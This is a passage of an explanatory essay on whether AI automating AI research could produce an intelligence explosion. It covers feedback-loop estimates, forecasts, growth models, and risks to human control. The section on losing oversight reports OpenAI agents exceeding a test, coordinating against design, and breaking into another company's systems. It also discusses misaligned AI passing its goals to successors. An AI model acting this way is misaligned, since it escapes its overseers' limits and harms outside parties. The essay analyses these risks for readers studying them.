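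If researchers make the algorithms 10% more efficient, the next models score about 0.6 points higher. Each point adds 9% to research effort, so effort rises by about 5.5%. But the next discoveries are harder, and when r is 1 the company needs 10% more effort to keep up its old pace. AI supplies a little over half of that increase, and new staff and chips have to supply the rest.

### How rough the estimate is

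Small changes to the inputs can reverse the result.

| Assumption | Needed per ECI point | Estimated per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year | 18% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve 10-fold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Researchers count for a third of research effort, chips for the rest | 15% | 3% |
| AI raised productivity only 1.2-fold over the first eight points | 15% | 15% over the last eight |

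In the third row, the loop is already strong enough. The tenfold figure comes from a published estimate for the whole process of building a model, but it fits the index badly. Algorithms improving that fast would add 15 points a year on their own, but Anthropic's models took more than a year to gain 16 points from all causes.

The fourth row is harder to dismiss. The staff survey was about people's own output, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that research as a whole gains less, because people are only one of its inputs. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. That figure is for Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for a different model, Opus 4.8.

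As the last row shows, an average can hide a trend. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If they are right, the loop could be close to the threshold now, even though the average since February 2025 is well below it.

AI companies could narrow this down by publishing the training compute of models released since 2024 and their research spending on staff, experiments and running AI. The share spent on running AI matters most, and no company has published it. Cunningham and colleagues infer from older studies that one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of a model. To reach the threshold, a company would have to spend half its research budget on running AI if the figure is 30%, and all of it if the figure is 15%. A randomised trial could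 measure the gain directly by giving some researchers the newest model while others keep the previous one.

### Whether progress is accelerating

A strong enough loop should eventually make AI capabilities improve faster. The main sign of this so far is the doubling that METR found at Anthropic, though Bot Mutiny reported that METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

Growing computing power could produce the same pattern. By the calibration's figures, algorithms that improve threefold a year add about 7 ECI points a year, while training compute, which has grown four- to fivefold a year, adds about 10. A company that bought chips faster would therefore raise its ECI scores faster even if AI did none of its research. A single large training run could also look like acceleration, because ten times the usual compute adds about 15 points at once.

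Training compute is unlikely to explain a lasting doubling, because it would have to grow about 60-fold a year. METR, which saw Anthropic's figures, was also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But companies can also buy more training material. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a $10 billion industry that hires experts to design simulated jobs, such as a cross-border company buyout, with documents and criteria for success. AI companies buy thousands of these to train their models. Almost no figures exist for what each company spends on data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the acceleration data explains.

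METR's time horizon is weaker evidence of a loop. It doubled every seven months before 2024. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, partly because new models had kept to the faster trend that began in 2024. A strengthening loop would make the trend keep speeding up, rather than speed up once and then hold steady. AI also did very little AI research in 2024, when the trend sped up.

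Burtsev goes further and argues that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. More staff or chips can speed up research while the feedback stays weak, and a loop that has only just crossed the threshold amplifies too slowly for anyone to notice.

He also shows that companies may cross the threshold together even if none crosses it alone. Suppose each of two companies gets back 0.6 of every improvement it makes, through its own research, and 0.5 of every improvement its rival makes. The combined return is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1. Anthropic's figures could therefore understate the strength of the loop across the industry.

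### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, estimates how much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in three steps:

1. Part of the progress comes from growth in training compute, so algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total.
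2. If experiments matter as much as researchers, researchers' speed has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries faster, so after several months the necessary speed-up is perhaps ten times.

Her result is between Redwood's guess of five and the 40 that Redwood derived from Anthropic's estimate. She notes that it matches informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who now say they get about 12 times as much done. Staff reports are poor evidence of the amount, but an increase is plausible.

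This does not show that the gain per ECI point has passed 15%. Even if we count researchers as the only input, a rise from 4 to 12 times implies a gain of at least 15% per point only if the models gained about seven points or fewer in between. At the doubled pace, Anthropic's models would probably have gained more than that. The public data are better evidence of faster progress on the index than of a bigger effect per point.

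Cotra's third step suggests a way to test the loop's strength. Discoveries keep getting harder, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. If progress slows again while AI does as much research as before, the loop was weaker than it looked. According to Lorica and Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check this because of Anthropic's redactions.

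### Naam's case against an explosion

The futurist Ramez Naam, usually an optimist about technology, argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He uses the same model as Cunningham and colleagues, whose figures give a shortfall of less than a factor of two. His range is defensible, since giving researchers a third of the weight is enough to make the loop five times too weak.

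He points out that maintaining the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources and that ideas get harder to find. He is right about both, but r already accounts for them, so they are not reasons to think the loop is weaker than the calculation suggests. He also thinks better AI may be needed just to maintain the present pace, and Cotra's third step supports this. The disagreement is over whether AI's help will grow faster than the difficulty of making progress.

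Later tests, such as Epoch AI's trial of models on its own work, have supported Naam's point that real research is harder than benchmarks. His claim that there are no signs of acceleration has held up worst. He published it on 27 September, less than six weeks before METR's assessment came out. He could still argue that the evidence comes mainly from one company.

Naam admits he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and he asks for better data. He rejects the idea of a sudden explosion but expects progress to remain very fast compared with almost any other technology.

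### Patel's case for superintelligence by 2030

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thought earlier this year that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks automated research will then produce so much progress in one year that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030.

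Patel's main argument is an analogy with mathematics. In 2023 a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in autumn 2026 an AI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that the system solved the problem without that ability.

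He then argues that AI research needs this ability even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, so a long list of settled conjectures is worth little to them without new theory. AI companies mainly want methods that work, and a system that tries thousands of combinations of known ideas could find many. His example is the Transformer. Researchers already knew that attention, its central mechanism, was useful, and a friend of his at an AI company thinks someone could have invented the design two years earlier.

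The difference in goals is real and supports Patel's position. But the analogy is weaker on checking results, because a computer can check a proof with little computing power, whereas checking a training method takes much more. Small-scale tests need less, but they could have led researchers to undervalue the Transformer.

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers critics, including a reader who uses AI at work every day and wrote that he saw nothing like this progress. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything and says that GPT-6 can't replace his video editor. He replies that GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at nearly every task, and that automated research could compress that much progress into a year. This answers the reader, because AI can be poor at most jobs and good at AI research. But companies got from GPT-3 to GPT-6 partly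 by using far more chips and data, so the comparison doesn't show that research alone could repeat the jump.

Another critic argued that most of the work lies in turning vague goals into measures that AI can't cheat on. Patel suggests several measures:

- how well a model predicts text it has not seen
- how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game
- how many open mathematical problems it solves
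- whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity

He adds that good learning methods tend to spread to other tasks. Researchers designed the Transformer for translation, but it also works for images. That is a good reason to expect some gains to carry over, but it only partly answers the critic. How well a model predicts text is an excellent measure of pretraining, but no single number measures whether a model does a messy job well, and AI agents do cheat on measures.

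The same critic accused Patel of assuming that AI would automate the production of data. Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic data, which machine learning researchers can produce without expertise in any other field. Automated researchers could do that work too, so the finding supports Patel against a common objection. However, the comparison covers only pretraining, and companies pay outside experts to create much of the material they use in later stages of training.

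### What AI researchers think

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

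They disagreed much more about speed. Sixteen doubted explosive growth on technical grounds. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder to automate. Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

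Field and colleagues offer reasons to distrust both academics and company researchers. Academics told them that academic culture rewards criticism and that talk of an intelligence explosion can make a researcher look like a crackpot. Company researchers see progress first-hand, but people who believe in an intelligence explosion are more likely to join these companies, and the companies also need to impress investors.

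The interviews are useful for the reasons people give, not for the percentages. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, whom they found partly by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and partly through personal recommendations. People who took the subject seriously were probably more likely to agree to an interview. An AI model sorted the answers into some of the categories, and the interviews predate nearly all of the evidence from 2026.

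### Forecasts

In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecast relied on METR's time horizon, but nobody knows how long a horizon such an AI needs. In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers, and their dates moved only slightly earlier.

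The larger change came on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. The term means an AI that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than the world's best human researchers with no AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They estimated the 2027 date in several ways.

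| Assumption | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's research judgement keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's reported productivity gains keep growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's automation levels keep rising as they have | late 2027 |
| The research gain per ECI point keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, using only runs in which AI already speeds up progress 1.7-fold | February 2027 |

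The fourth row extrapolates much the same quantity that Cunningham and colleagues put at 9%. The methods agree fairly well but are far from independent, because most use Anthropic's data or METR's analysis of it. Even the most aggressive forecast that Lifland and colleagues made in August gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. They mostly conclude that their model was wrong, but such a surprise is also a reason to doubt the measurement. If the true speed-up is the 1.4-fold that METR found across all developers, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has sped up progress only about 1.3-fold.

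Others give longer or less certain dates. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey from August 2025, in which experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8%. They also cite Jack Clark of Anthropic, who in May gave a 60% chance of an AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Paul Christiano argued in 2018 for a gradual takeoff. He now sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

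In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%, and Ege Erdil, who led the study of chess programs, puts it at about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is compatible with his 20% estimate because he is very unsure about the pace.

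## From faster AI research to faster economic growth

The fifth premise is that gains in AI research carry over to general ability and to the wider world. It could fail even if progress inside AI companies kept accelerating, because the loop needs only what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities, those that help find better algorithms.

Broad capabilities raise economic output. Whether they accelerate along with algorithms depends on how much each further gain in algorithms improves them. Suppose one doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes six months and makes AI 8% more useful to ordinary businesses. The next doubling takes four months and adds 4%, and the one after that takes three months and adds 2%. Algorithms are then improving twice as fast as at the start, but growth in usefulness has slowed from about 1.3% a month to 0.7%.

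Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Larger training runs might be enough to surpass people at improving algorithms but not at practical work, where developers lack data. For example, a company can generate millions of attempts at speeding up a training program, but it has far fewer records of how a good hospital manager settles a dispute between two departments.

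The fields most likely to advance along with AI research are those where a computer can check the results, such as software development, games and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues also expect breakthroughs in computational chemistry that lead to new materials. Chemistry is a less certain case, because somebody still has to make a simulated material and test it. Results from 2026 fit this pattern so far. That autumn, AI systems proved famous theorems, but no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Chan and colleagues note that a long period of narrow superhuman ability would give society more time to respond.

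Narrow gains could still lead to broader ones. An AI system optimized only for benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, or one that keeps learning while people use it. Either would help in almost every field. The gap between narrow and broad capabilities may therefore be temporary, though nobody can say how long it would last.

### Chips and money in the loop

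If the stock of chips isn't fixed, AI can help engineers design better ones, and the money it earns can pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines both effects in one model of economic growth. In the model, progress in one research sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in all of them.

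Growth in the model becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if these technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if none of them could do so alone. Davidson and colleagues matched one simulation to trends in AI progress. In it, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a mathematical singularity within six years.

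The 5% is surprisingly small, but it assumes that software research is already fully automated, which is a demanding starting point. The result still holds if some tasks resist automation, provided that AI takes over the others fast enough. The six-year figure only indicates how strongly the loops reinforce each other in the model, and is not a forecast of infinite output.

Cunningham and colleagues derive a simpler condition, in which the strengths of three loops have to add up to more than 1:

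- the software loop
- the loop in which output pays for larger training runs and more data
- the loop in which output pays for more computing power for research

Their rough figures for the present put the software loop at about 0.6, so the loops that run through money would have to supply the other 0.4 to bring the total to 1. If each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises output by a proportion e, larger training runs contribute 6.5e, where 6.5 is the response of capability to training compute. If computing power makes up two thirds of research effort, research computing adds another two thirds of that amount. Leaving data aside, the total passes 1 when e is nearly 4%.

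If each point raised output by nearly 4%, the 16 points that Anthropic's models gained in little more than a year would have raised it by about 80%. The world economy has grown far less than that.

But "output" can also mean a single company's revenue, and Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is plainly already at work in that sense. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. If their models gain about 15 points a year, revenue grows between 7% and 8% for each point, which would be enough for the loop. But this calculation attributes all the growth to better models, when some of it comes from customers who are only now adopting what older models could do. Investors also still fund most of the companies' spending. And a company can buy more chips without driving up their price only while it is a small part of the market.

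### Fast loops and slow ones

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three loops could sustain accelerating progress by itself.

| Loop | Time before a gain feeds back | What it requires | Forethought's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Weeks or months | AI that can do AI research, and chips for experiments | about 50% |
| Chip technology | Often years, because new processes need new equipment | AI that can do hardware research, with laboratories and trial production | about 65% |
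| Chip production | Years, unless machines learn to build factories much faster | Machines that can build and run chip plants and supply them with materials and power | about 80% |

The slower feedback loops, which work through better chips and more chips, are more likely to sustain accelerating growth. This fits estimates that returns to research effort are much higher for chips than for AI software. Making more chips requires no discoveries, since a second factory can be a copy of the first. If machines could do all the work of building and supplying factories, twice as many factories could build new ones twice as fast.

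A full industrial loop would extend that process to mines, power stations and the robots themselves. It is the most demanding of these loops because AI would have to do physical work across many industries, and each new plant needs land, permits and electricity. Public opposition is another obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local resistance. Tadepalli leaves new chips out of his model for a related reason. He thinks they are unlikely to join the loop on the short timescales that worry people.

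Even if the software feedback loop stopped after a few months, progress could therefore still accelerate later through hardware. That acceleration would be slower and much easier for outsiders to see, because nobody can build thousands of factories in secret.

### Why growth might explode

Standard models of economic growth generally predict explosive growth if AI can replace people in most or all kinds of work. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) define explosive growth as a year in which world output is at least 30% above its previous peak, roughly ten times the usual growth of a rich country. They give three arguments for expecting it.

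The first argument is about increasing returns. If a country doubled its factories and its workers, it could roughly double its output by copying what it already does. Better ideas would raise output further, since everyone can use the same idea at once. Until now, investment could buy more factories but not a larger population. If it can also buy AI workers, higher output pays for more workers and more research, which raise output again.

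To account for ideas getting harder to find, Erdil and Besiroglu use an r of about 0.32, an estimate for the whole American economy. Growth in their model then accelerates if doubling the number of machines and AI workers, with no new ideas, would raise output by at least 60%, which is less than the full doubling that copying would allow.

Their second argument requires only cheap AI workers, not new ideas. They assume that software can become as efficient as the brain, which they take to perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At 2023 hardware prices, the computing power for one such worker cost about $15,000. If the economy invested about a fifth of its output, as Western countries ordinarily do, it would then grow by more than 30% a year. The result is sensitive to the hardware price, and at $50,000 per worker the same growth would require investing 46% of output.

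The third argument is that quickly automating much of the economy would cause a large jump in output, even if growth then slowed. Robin Hanson had reached a similar conclusion in 2001. In his model, machine intelligence raised economic growth from 4.3% a year to around 40%.

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections to explosive growth from AI and say that many lack numbers. For example, a shortage of land or energy would eventually limit growth, but critics rarely calculate how much growth could happen first. They take regulation more seriously, though they think it would have to be global and lasting to prevent an explosion. They give about even odds that widespread automation followed by explosive growth will happen this century.

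The argument depends on AI being able to replace people across the economy, and a system that can write software but can't repair a pipe doesn't meet that condition. Machines as capable as the average worker would meet it without superhuman intelligence, if they were cheap and could do physical work. An economic explosion could therefore happen without an intelligence explosion. It's also possible for AI to improve explosively in a narrow range of abilities while economic growth stays much as it was.

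### Why growth might stay slow

Economists who expect slower growth often use similar models but assume that many tasks will remain hard to automate for a long time. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) ask how much automation contributed to past growth. They estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automating a task therefore helps mainly by moving it from a slowly improving worker to a rapidly improving machine. At 3 points a year, the machine's relative productivity doubles about every 23 years, so much of the benefit comes long after the task is automated.

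*Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a discussion with the researchers, reports that automation accounts for about half of past growth in their analysis. But the tasks that people still do limit the gains from automating the rest, as in the Baumol effect. Charles Jones illustrates this with software, which makes up about 2% of American output. Even an infinite amount of software would make the country only about 2% richer, because everything else would be as scarce as before.

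The example is convincing for more of today's software, but it is a poor guide to software that takes over other people's jobs, because those tasks would account for far more than 2% of output. By the same kind of calculation, an unlimited supply of tasks that make up half of output would double total output. The forecast therefore depends mostly on how many tasks AI can do and how soon.

Jones and Tonetti's projections vary widely with that assumption. An early version of their paper projected that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100, according to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). In their fastest scenario, which applies the pace of Moore's law everywhere, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), from the blog Bayesian Investor.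 One year of growth at that rate would be more than three times the entire 4% gain. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because they expect automation to come earlier.

The best-known low estimate came from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. In 2024 he calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He got this figure by multiplying the share of economic activity that AI would affect, a little under 5%, by an average cost saving of about 14%.

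Acemoglu's method was a reasonable way to estimate the effect of the chatbots of 2023, but it is now mainly of historical interest. He took his figures for savings from early experiments with tasks such as writing and customer support, and set aside the possibility that AI would transform scientific research, which he thought unlikely within ten years. AI agents have since begun to complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so both the share of work affected and the savings could be much larger than he assumed.

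### What the statistics show so far

Businesses have changed more slowly than the models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. That is far below a growth rate of 30% a year. It is about twice Acemoglu's ceiling in less than a third of the time, although the survey and Acemoglu may measure productivity differently.

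The national figures are disputed. Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the past decade (Fortune, 2026). He thinks companies are starting to benefit from earlier investment in AI, but wants to see several more periods of growth before calling it a trend.

*AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article reprinted in The Nightly, gives a less hopeful estimate of about 1.9%. That is just below a long-run average of about 2% but above Brynjolfsson's average for the past decade, so the disagreement is partly about what to compare 2025 with. The article also cites an estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard that spending on data centres and related capital accounted for about 90% of American growth in the first half of 2025. That growth came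 from building AI rather than from the gains other businesses make by using it.

Forecasters are nonetheless beginning to count on those gains. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget forecasts for the US Congress, added an AI productivity adjustment to its baseline for the first time. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns that policies that depend on the extra growth will be expensive if it doesn't happen.

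In a 2021 paper, William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, looked for signs that an "economic singularity" was approaching, which he defined as a boundary after which economic growth rises rapidly. An earlier draft set the threshold at 20% a year. He studied how growth could accelerate through a growing stock of computers and software that can replace labour. If the elasticity of substitution between this capital and labour is above 1, the capital earns a rising share of income. Output then depends more and more on the part of the economy that improves fastest, and some of that output pays for more capital.

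In one of Nordhaus's simulations, where capital improved by 10% a year and the elasticity was 1.25, growth took about 70 years to become explosive. He proposed six tests, mostly for signs that the process has begun. The table compares the results in his draft, which used American data up to about 2015, with the July 2026 ratings in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*.

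| Test | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's rating in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Ambiguous | Not included |
| Productivity growth is rising | Failed | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Passed | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Failed | Not included |
| Information technology's share of capital is rising | Passed | Mild to strong evidence |
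| Official statistics are missing rapid productivity growth | Failed | Not included |

Even the two tests that passed suggested a distant date. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth exceeded 20% a year once capital received about 80% of income, which would happen around 2100 if the trend he measured continued. He concluded that the singularity was not near. But he got the date by extending a slow trend in a straight line, and an explosion would depart sharply from such a trend, so the tests are better at showing that an explosion hadn't started than at predicting when one might.

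The fourth test may also be a mistake. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab dropped it because machines that no longer needed workers might produce more and more per unit of capital. If so, capital would fall relative to output during an explosion, so a failed test is little evidence against one.

The lab tracks 12 indicators, including interest rates and electricity generation. Six are neutral, four give mild evidence of a transformation and two give strong evidence, and the lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". The two strong ratings are weaker evidence than they sound, because the lab compares each indicator's recent values with its 2010 level, so a rise that merely continues an old trend can count as strong evidence. Output and productivity, which matter most here, show no break from their usual growth.

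### How much adoption and institutions matter

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that we should expect AI to affect the economy slowly. They distinguished progress in AI methods from turning those methods into products and from the adoption of those products. Adoption can go only as fast as people, organisations and laws change. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because their owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines around it. Faster AI research would bring better methods sooner, but organisations would still have to do most of the comparable redesign.

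The comparison is strongest for hospitals, courts and other institutions where mistakes are costly. The limits Amodei describes on the returns to intelligence lead to a similar conclusion about medicine. The comparison is weaker for work that a customer can buy ready-made, since a business that uses an AI agent to keep its accounts doesn't need a new building. New companies that start with AI could also replace competitors that are slow to reorganise.

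In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject with Rishi Bommasani in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI". They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence will follow. They still think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does work that a computer can verify and how well it does open-ended work, which is close to the distinction between narrow and broad capabilities.

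This is a strong argument against expecting the whole economy to change within months of a breakthrough, but it is much less reassuring about effects that don't depend on wide adoption. An AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for customers or regulators, so a few companies could make years' worth of AI progress before it appeared in national statistics. Cunningham and colleagues add that during such an acceleration, even a small technical lead could become a large gap in power between companies or countries.

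Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, reaches a similar conclusion from his own theory of weak links. The large benefits are delayed because faster growth requires AI to take over the vast majority of the weak links, but someone who wants to do harm may need to damage only one. Jones gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Defenders would also have AI, and attackers face practical obstacles, but such an attack could still happen while nearly every business was working much as it does now.

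## What an intelligence explosion would mean for human control and power

People usually make a technology safe by using it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. An intelligence explosion would leave less time for this. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord points out that if each new model is a much bigger jump than the last, society can't learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. Some mistakes might also be impossible to undo. For these reasons, many researchers see very fast progress as a catastrophic risk, although it could bring medical cures years or decades earlier.

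Chan and colleagues, who include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, describe three routes to disaster. AI capabilities could advance faster than society can respond, people could lose oversight of the research process, and a small technical lead could become overwhelming power. The routes depend on different premises, and none requires growth to infinity.

### Less time to respond

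An AI that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks would be dangerous whenever it arrived. An intelligence explosion would bring it sooner and leave less time to prepare, which matters most where defenders can't speed up as much as attackers. Defenders can largely keep up in computer security, because AI also finds and repairs flaws, though organisations still take time to act on what it finds. They are at a greater disadvantage in biology. As Chan and colleagues note, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and administer it to each person. If AI cut vaccine design from a year to a week but the other steps still took nine months, defenders would need more than nine months to respond.

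This route depends on the fifth premise, that gains in AI research carry over to other abilities, but it doesn't require a full explosion. If five years of progress happened in one, governments and hospitals would have one year to make changes they would otherwise have made over five, even if progress then stalled. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts a much larger speed-up, with a century of technological progress in less than ten years. It argues that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than humanity's, so research effort will grow far faster once AI does a large share of the thinking. That forecast is harder to defend than a speed-up in AI alone, because most technologies also need laboratories and factories.

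Chan and colleagues accept that slow physical work could hold back new technologies even after AI surpassed people at everything. This is reassuring about weapons nobody has invented yet, but not about attacks that need only computers.

AI might also be superhuman only in narrow fields for a long time, which would give society more time to prepare for most dangers. But hacking would be among the first dangers to arrive, because a computer can easily check whether an attempt has worked.

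### Losing oversight of the research

Good's optimism depended on the first ultraintelligent machine being docile. If AI systems build their own successors, every generation has to be docile, and somebody has to be able to tell whether it is. Chan and colleagues expect that as people do less of the research, they will lose the opportunity to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. AI systems could do the checking instead, but nobody yet knows how to make them reliable at it, and recent models have become harder to oversee.

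Formal human approval of an AI's successor might not help much. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, compares the researchers giving approval to a judge deciding on bail after a computer has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple program on a familiar question, researchers will find it even harder to overrule a superhuman AI that argues its successor is safe.

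The worst case is a misaligned AI that deliberately passes its aims on to its successors. Ord warns that a single such system could corrupt all the later ones. Each system would help build the next, and the developers might have no trustworthy one left to help them find the problem.

This route depends mainly on the first premise, that AI can do AI research. Research wouldn't have to speed up, since a company could lose track of automated research even at today's pace. Faster research would make the problem worse by leaving less time to check each change. For humanity to lose control permanently, the AI would also need broad abilities in the world, so that outcome depends on the fifth premise too.

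Developers already have some trouble controlling their systems. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned test, worked together although OpenAI had meant them to work separately, and broke into another company's systems. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these caused no known real-world harm. The incidents show that agents sometimes ignore the limits developers set, but they are weaker evidence that an AI would sabotage its successor. People also discovered these incidents, and would be less likely to do so if agents were more capable and fewer people were watching.

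One reply is that AI can speed up safety research too, and Claude agents did well in Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models. Ord still expects the dangerous work to speed up more, because deliberation within companies and society's understanding of AI can't keep pace with AI research.

Conitzer calls fully automated alignment research "a contradiction in terms". Building the AI that takes over all later alignment work would itself be alignment work, the last that people did, and they would have to do it without that AI's help. He thinks such a system would be better than nothing but compares relying on it to a "Hail Mary", a desperate last throw in American football. His argument is convincing against a complete handover but weaker against a gradual one, in which people check the work of each slightly better system before trusting it to help with the next. Those checks take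 time, which an explosion would make scarce.

### What a lead is worth

Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B when A's AI becomes good enough to make research ten times faster. B reaches the same level three months later. By then A has made 30 months' worth of progress at the old pace. Both companies then advance at the new speed, so the gap remains 30 months' worth of old-pace progress, although B is still only three months behind by the calendar.

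Thirty months is a long time in AI. Claude's time horizon grew from four minutes to 12 hours in less than that. With a twofold speed-up, roughly what METR found at Anthropic, the same three-month lead would amount to only six months.

Chan and colleagues fear what a state, a company or a faction might do with a large lead in AI. Checks on power work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre everyone else. A state could turn a modest advantage in military research into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. A few people with secret access to the best model could use it to influence important decision-makers. Rivals who feared such a lead might also attack before it became decisive.

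This route needs the third and fourth premises to hold long enough to open a large gap, and the fifth to hold in a field that brings power. Several years of progress in one year might be enough for an advantage in hacking, but overcoming a country with nuclear weapons would probably take far more. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that on one view military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and argues that the lead required for dominance may be large and hard to establish. A company 30 months ahead in software would still have to wait for factories to produce such weapons.

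*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the opposite view, that once AI does all the research, any gap "could only grow over time". That is true only if progress keeps accelerating and the rival learns nothing from the leader. In the example, the gap stops growing once both companies have sped up. If A then reaches a ceiling, B reaches it three months later, so A has to use its advantage before B catches up.

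Rivals may also catch up sooner by copying. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. But if progress were ten times faster, a four-month lag would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace. The lag could also grow if the leader kept its best models for its own research, where competitors couldn't study their output.

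AI could weaken a check on power even without an intelligence explosion. A government that depends on soldiers and officials has to keep enough of them willing to obey. If AI took over their work, even gradually, someone could seize power with the help of far fewer people.

### A game with two players

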